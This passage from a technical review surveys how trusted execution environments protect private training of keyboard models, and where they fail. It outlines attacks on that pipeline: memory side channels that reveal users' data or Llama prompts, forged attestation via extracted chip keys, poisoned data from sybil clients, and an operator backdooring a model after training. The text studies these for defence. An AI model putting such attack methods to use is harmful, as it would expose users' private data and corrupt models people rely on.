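The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, and larger ones will probably need graphics processors (GPUs). In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), training language models entirely inside an ordinary processor's TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long as training on a GPU. Only the newest GPUs, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support TEEs.

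Ge and colleagues instead have an unprotected GPU compute the gradients, while the TEE adds the noise and recomputes randomly chosen steps. If the TEE checks 5% of steps, for example, a trainer who cheats in 100 of them has a 0.6% chance ($0.95^{100}$) of escaping detection. The method added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time for language models. But it is meant to let a company that already holds the data prove to a regulator that it added the noise. It wouldn't suit Google's system, because an unprotected GPU would expose the training data to the operator.

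### Leaks through memory access

An operator can't read a TEE's memory, but it controls the software that allocates that memory and can watch which parts a program uses. Such indirect leaks are called side channels. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025) looked for them in the code Google had deployed to find new words for Gboard.

The code counts how often each entry occurs, then loops over the distinct entries, adding noise to each count and dropping the rare entries. An operator who wants to know whether someone visited site A or site B can add 99 fake uploads that name A. The loop then runs once if the target's upload also names A and twice if it names B. Zhang and colleagues could tell the two cases apart every time from the memory activity of a simplified version of the code.

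The published counts still satisfied DP, which limits what the output reveals but not what an observer learns while the program runs. A side channel can therefore make sybils useful to an attacker again, even when the program adds all the noise.

In a harder test, the target's site was one of 1,000 popular sites. The attackers could always tell whether it belonged to a group of 301 sites with less common endings, such as google.co.jp, which may reveal a person's country or language. When it did, they could often identify the site. They scored 0.44 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is always being right.

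Zhang and colleagues tried to hide the number of passes by adding a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average at the strictest setting. This worked for the stage that adds the noise, but memory use during the counting stage still revealed the target. Full protection would require the program to use memory the same way regardless of the data, which is usually slow.

Intel's chips have the same weakness. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) ran a Llama language model in a TDX machine and inferred what users had asked it by watching memory accesses while the model split the text into tokens and looked up each token's vector. Neither team attacked Google's training system, but a program that trains a keyboard model also has to look up the words people typed, so similar leaks are plausible. Intel and AMD exclude such leaks from their security guarantees and leave software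 developers to prevent them.

### Forged attestation

Other attacks target the chip's signing key. An attacker who extracts it can sign a false report that names the right program but contains the attacker's own public key. A phone would accept the report and encrypt its data with that key, and the attacker could then read the data.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with fully updated software by recording the traffic between processor and memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier researchers had estimated around $170,000 for such a set-up. With the keys, they could produce valid attestation reports for programs running without any protection. They also recovered secret keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. Both manufacturers consider physical attacks out of scope, and AMD plans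 no fix, according to the company's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

Outsiders would struggle to get physical access to the machines, but an operator that owns the data centre already has it. The operator, which attestation is supposed to check, may therefore be the party best able to forge it. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users of TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud". An operator could rent machines from an independent data centre, and some projects now verify where a chip is located or accept only chips known to be in secure places. People then have to trust the data centre's owner instead.

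Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips using only software, without physical access. An attacker who controls the machine can use that secret to forge a report for any version of the chip's software, including the latest, so updates don't help. A phone or key service could refuse all chips of that generation, but only after someone has discovered and published the flaw.

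Eichner and colleagues argue that TEEs split trust between the chip manufacturer and the operator, because privacy fails only if the hardware has a flaw and someone at the operator exploits it. The argument assumes that the two don't collude, which would be hard to believe if the operator attested its own chips. TEEs are an improvement for anyone worried about careless or curious staff, but if the operator is malicious, all the protection depends on the hardware.

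### Secure aggregation inside the hardware

One response is to limit what a broken TEE can reveal. The system that Gascón and Raykova presented in May 2026 runs secure aggregation inside TEEs, and committees of phones help decrypt only a noisy total. The system never decrypts individual values, even inside a TEE, so an attacker who can read the TEE's memory finds only encrypted values and the noisy total.

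Attestation shows that the server is running the published protocol, which a cryptographic protocol alone can't guarantee, and encryption keeps individual values hidden if the hardware fails. With both in place, an attacker would have to break the TEE and also control enough members of a committee to read one person's value.

So far the design covers only sums. Its first use is to measure how well Android's SafetyCore service detects unwanted content, by summing data such as how often its warnings are correct, not the content itself. The training system can't currently use the same protection because its programs need to read each person's text to compute gradients. Phones could compute the gradients themselves and have the TEEs sum them in encrypted form, but each phone would then have to download the current model and train it, as in the older system.

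Eichner and colleagues suggest splitting sensitive steps, especially those of the key service, among TEEs from different manufacturers in different data centres. An attacker would then need to break several kinds of chip.

### Auditors and the phone's own software

A phone can check that an access policy is in the public log, but it can't check whether the policy protects users' privacy. Eichner and colleagues accept that a mistaken or malicious policy could give too little privacy, and they rely on auditors to find such policies in the log. Auditors may find one only after phones have uploaded their data.

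Daly and colleagues give a short demonstration program that shows what an auditor has to look for. It adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to a running total and publishes the result. Suppose the true total is 100 without one person and 101 with that person. The program can publish 111 only if the person took part, in which case it does so with probability 1/21. It therefore can't guarantee a $\delta$ below 0.048, whereas Google's keyboard models use $10^{-10}$. If this program were in an access policy, phones would accept it like any other, so the protection would depend on someone reading the program.

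A real audit takes much more work, because the auditor has to read the training program, the software that runs it and, in the faster version of Google's platform, a Linux system underneath. Engineers can also load secret settings or private code while the program runs. DP holds whatever a person's data look like, so this needn't weaken it as long as the secret code handles one person's data at a time and keeps no information between people. If the code could combine records, it might replace everyone's data with copies of one person's, and the noise would then be far too small. The auditor has to confirm that the public part of the program prevents this.

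Such checks are useful in practice. Ge and colleagues cite a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy system was running with its privacy protection switched off.

The phone's software remains the hardest part to verify. It chooses what to upload, checks the attestation and encrypts the data. A dishonest app could skip the check or send a second, unencrypted copy elsewhere. Eichner and colleagues published Google's code for these steps and made phones record the evidence they receive, so that researchers can repeat the checks. But the code is built into larger, often proprietary apps, and outsiders may be unable to reproduce the exact version on a phone. On Android, attestation lets people verify much of what Google's servers do, but they still have to trust the app, which usually also comes from Google.

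### Poisoned data and attested clients

Attesting the server does not ensure that clients send real data. Cheu and colleagues state that the key service doesn't prevent fake inputs. A phone can encrypt false text as easily as real text, and the operator can upload any amount of false text through sybils (fake clients it controls).

Moving the training to the server does, however, prevent attackers from sending altered updates, their strongest form of attack. In Google's system, a Byzantine client can send only data, and the program on the server computes and clips the gradient. In experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, altered updates did more damage than poisoned data, even when a tenth as many attackers sent them.

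The program could also filter out suspicious gradients, since it can read them all inside the TEE without showing them to the operator. This would make robust aggregation compatible with secrecy, but not with DP. If the program averages 6,500 gradients clipped to length $C$, adding one person's data moves the average by at most about $C/6{,}500$. With Krum, one person's data could change which gradient the program applies, moving the result by up to $2C$. Hiding a change of that size would take about 13,000 times as much noise.

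Attestation also does not protect the model after training. The operator receives the model unencrypted and could add a backdoor before sending it to phones. To detect this, phones would have to compare the model they receive with a fingerprint signed inside the TEE.

Another option is to put TEEs on the clients. Daly and colleagues describe OpenFL, an Intel system in which clients train inside TEEs. Before the server accepts an update, a server-side TEE checks which code produced it, so a client can't submit an arbitrary update or, if the approved code adds noise, leave the noise out. Training inside TEEs also protects the model's owner, because clients can't copy the model.

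A client's TEE can't verify that its input data are true. A hospital could relabel its scans before they enter the TEE, and the approved code, running correctly, would compute a poisoned update. The client also physically holds the chip, which makes attacks like TEE.fail easier. With one extracted key, an attacker could sign attestation reports for any number of sybils.

Hospitals can buy servers with TEEs, but Eichner and colleagues noted in 2024 that TEEs were not widely available on consumer devices. This may be changing. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced an isolated virtual machine for Android phones, designed to protect personal data even if an attacker takes over the operating system. Ang and Jiang present it as a safeguard for AI assistants, not for federated learning. If phones could also use it to prove which code prepared an upload, a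 server could reject uploads from altered apps, but not false text typed into a genuine one.
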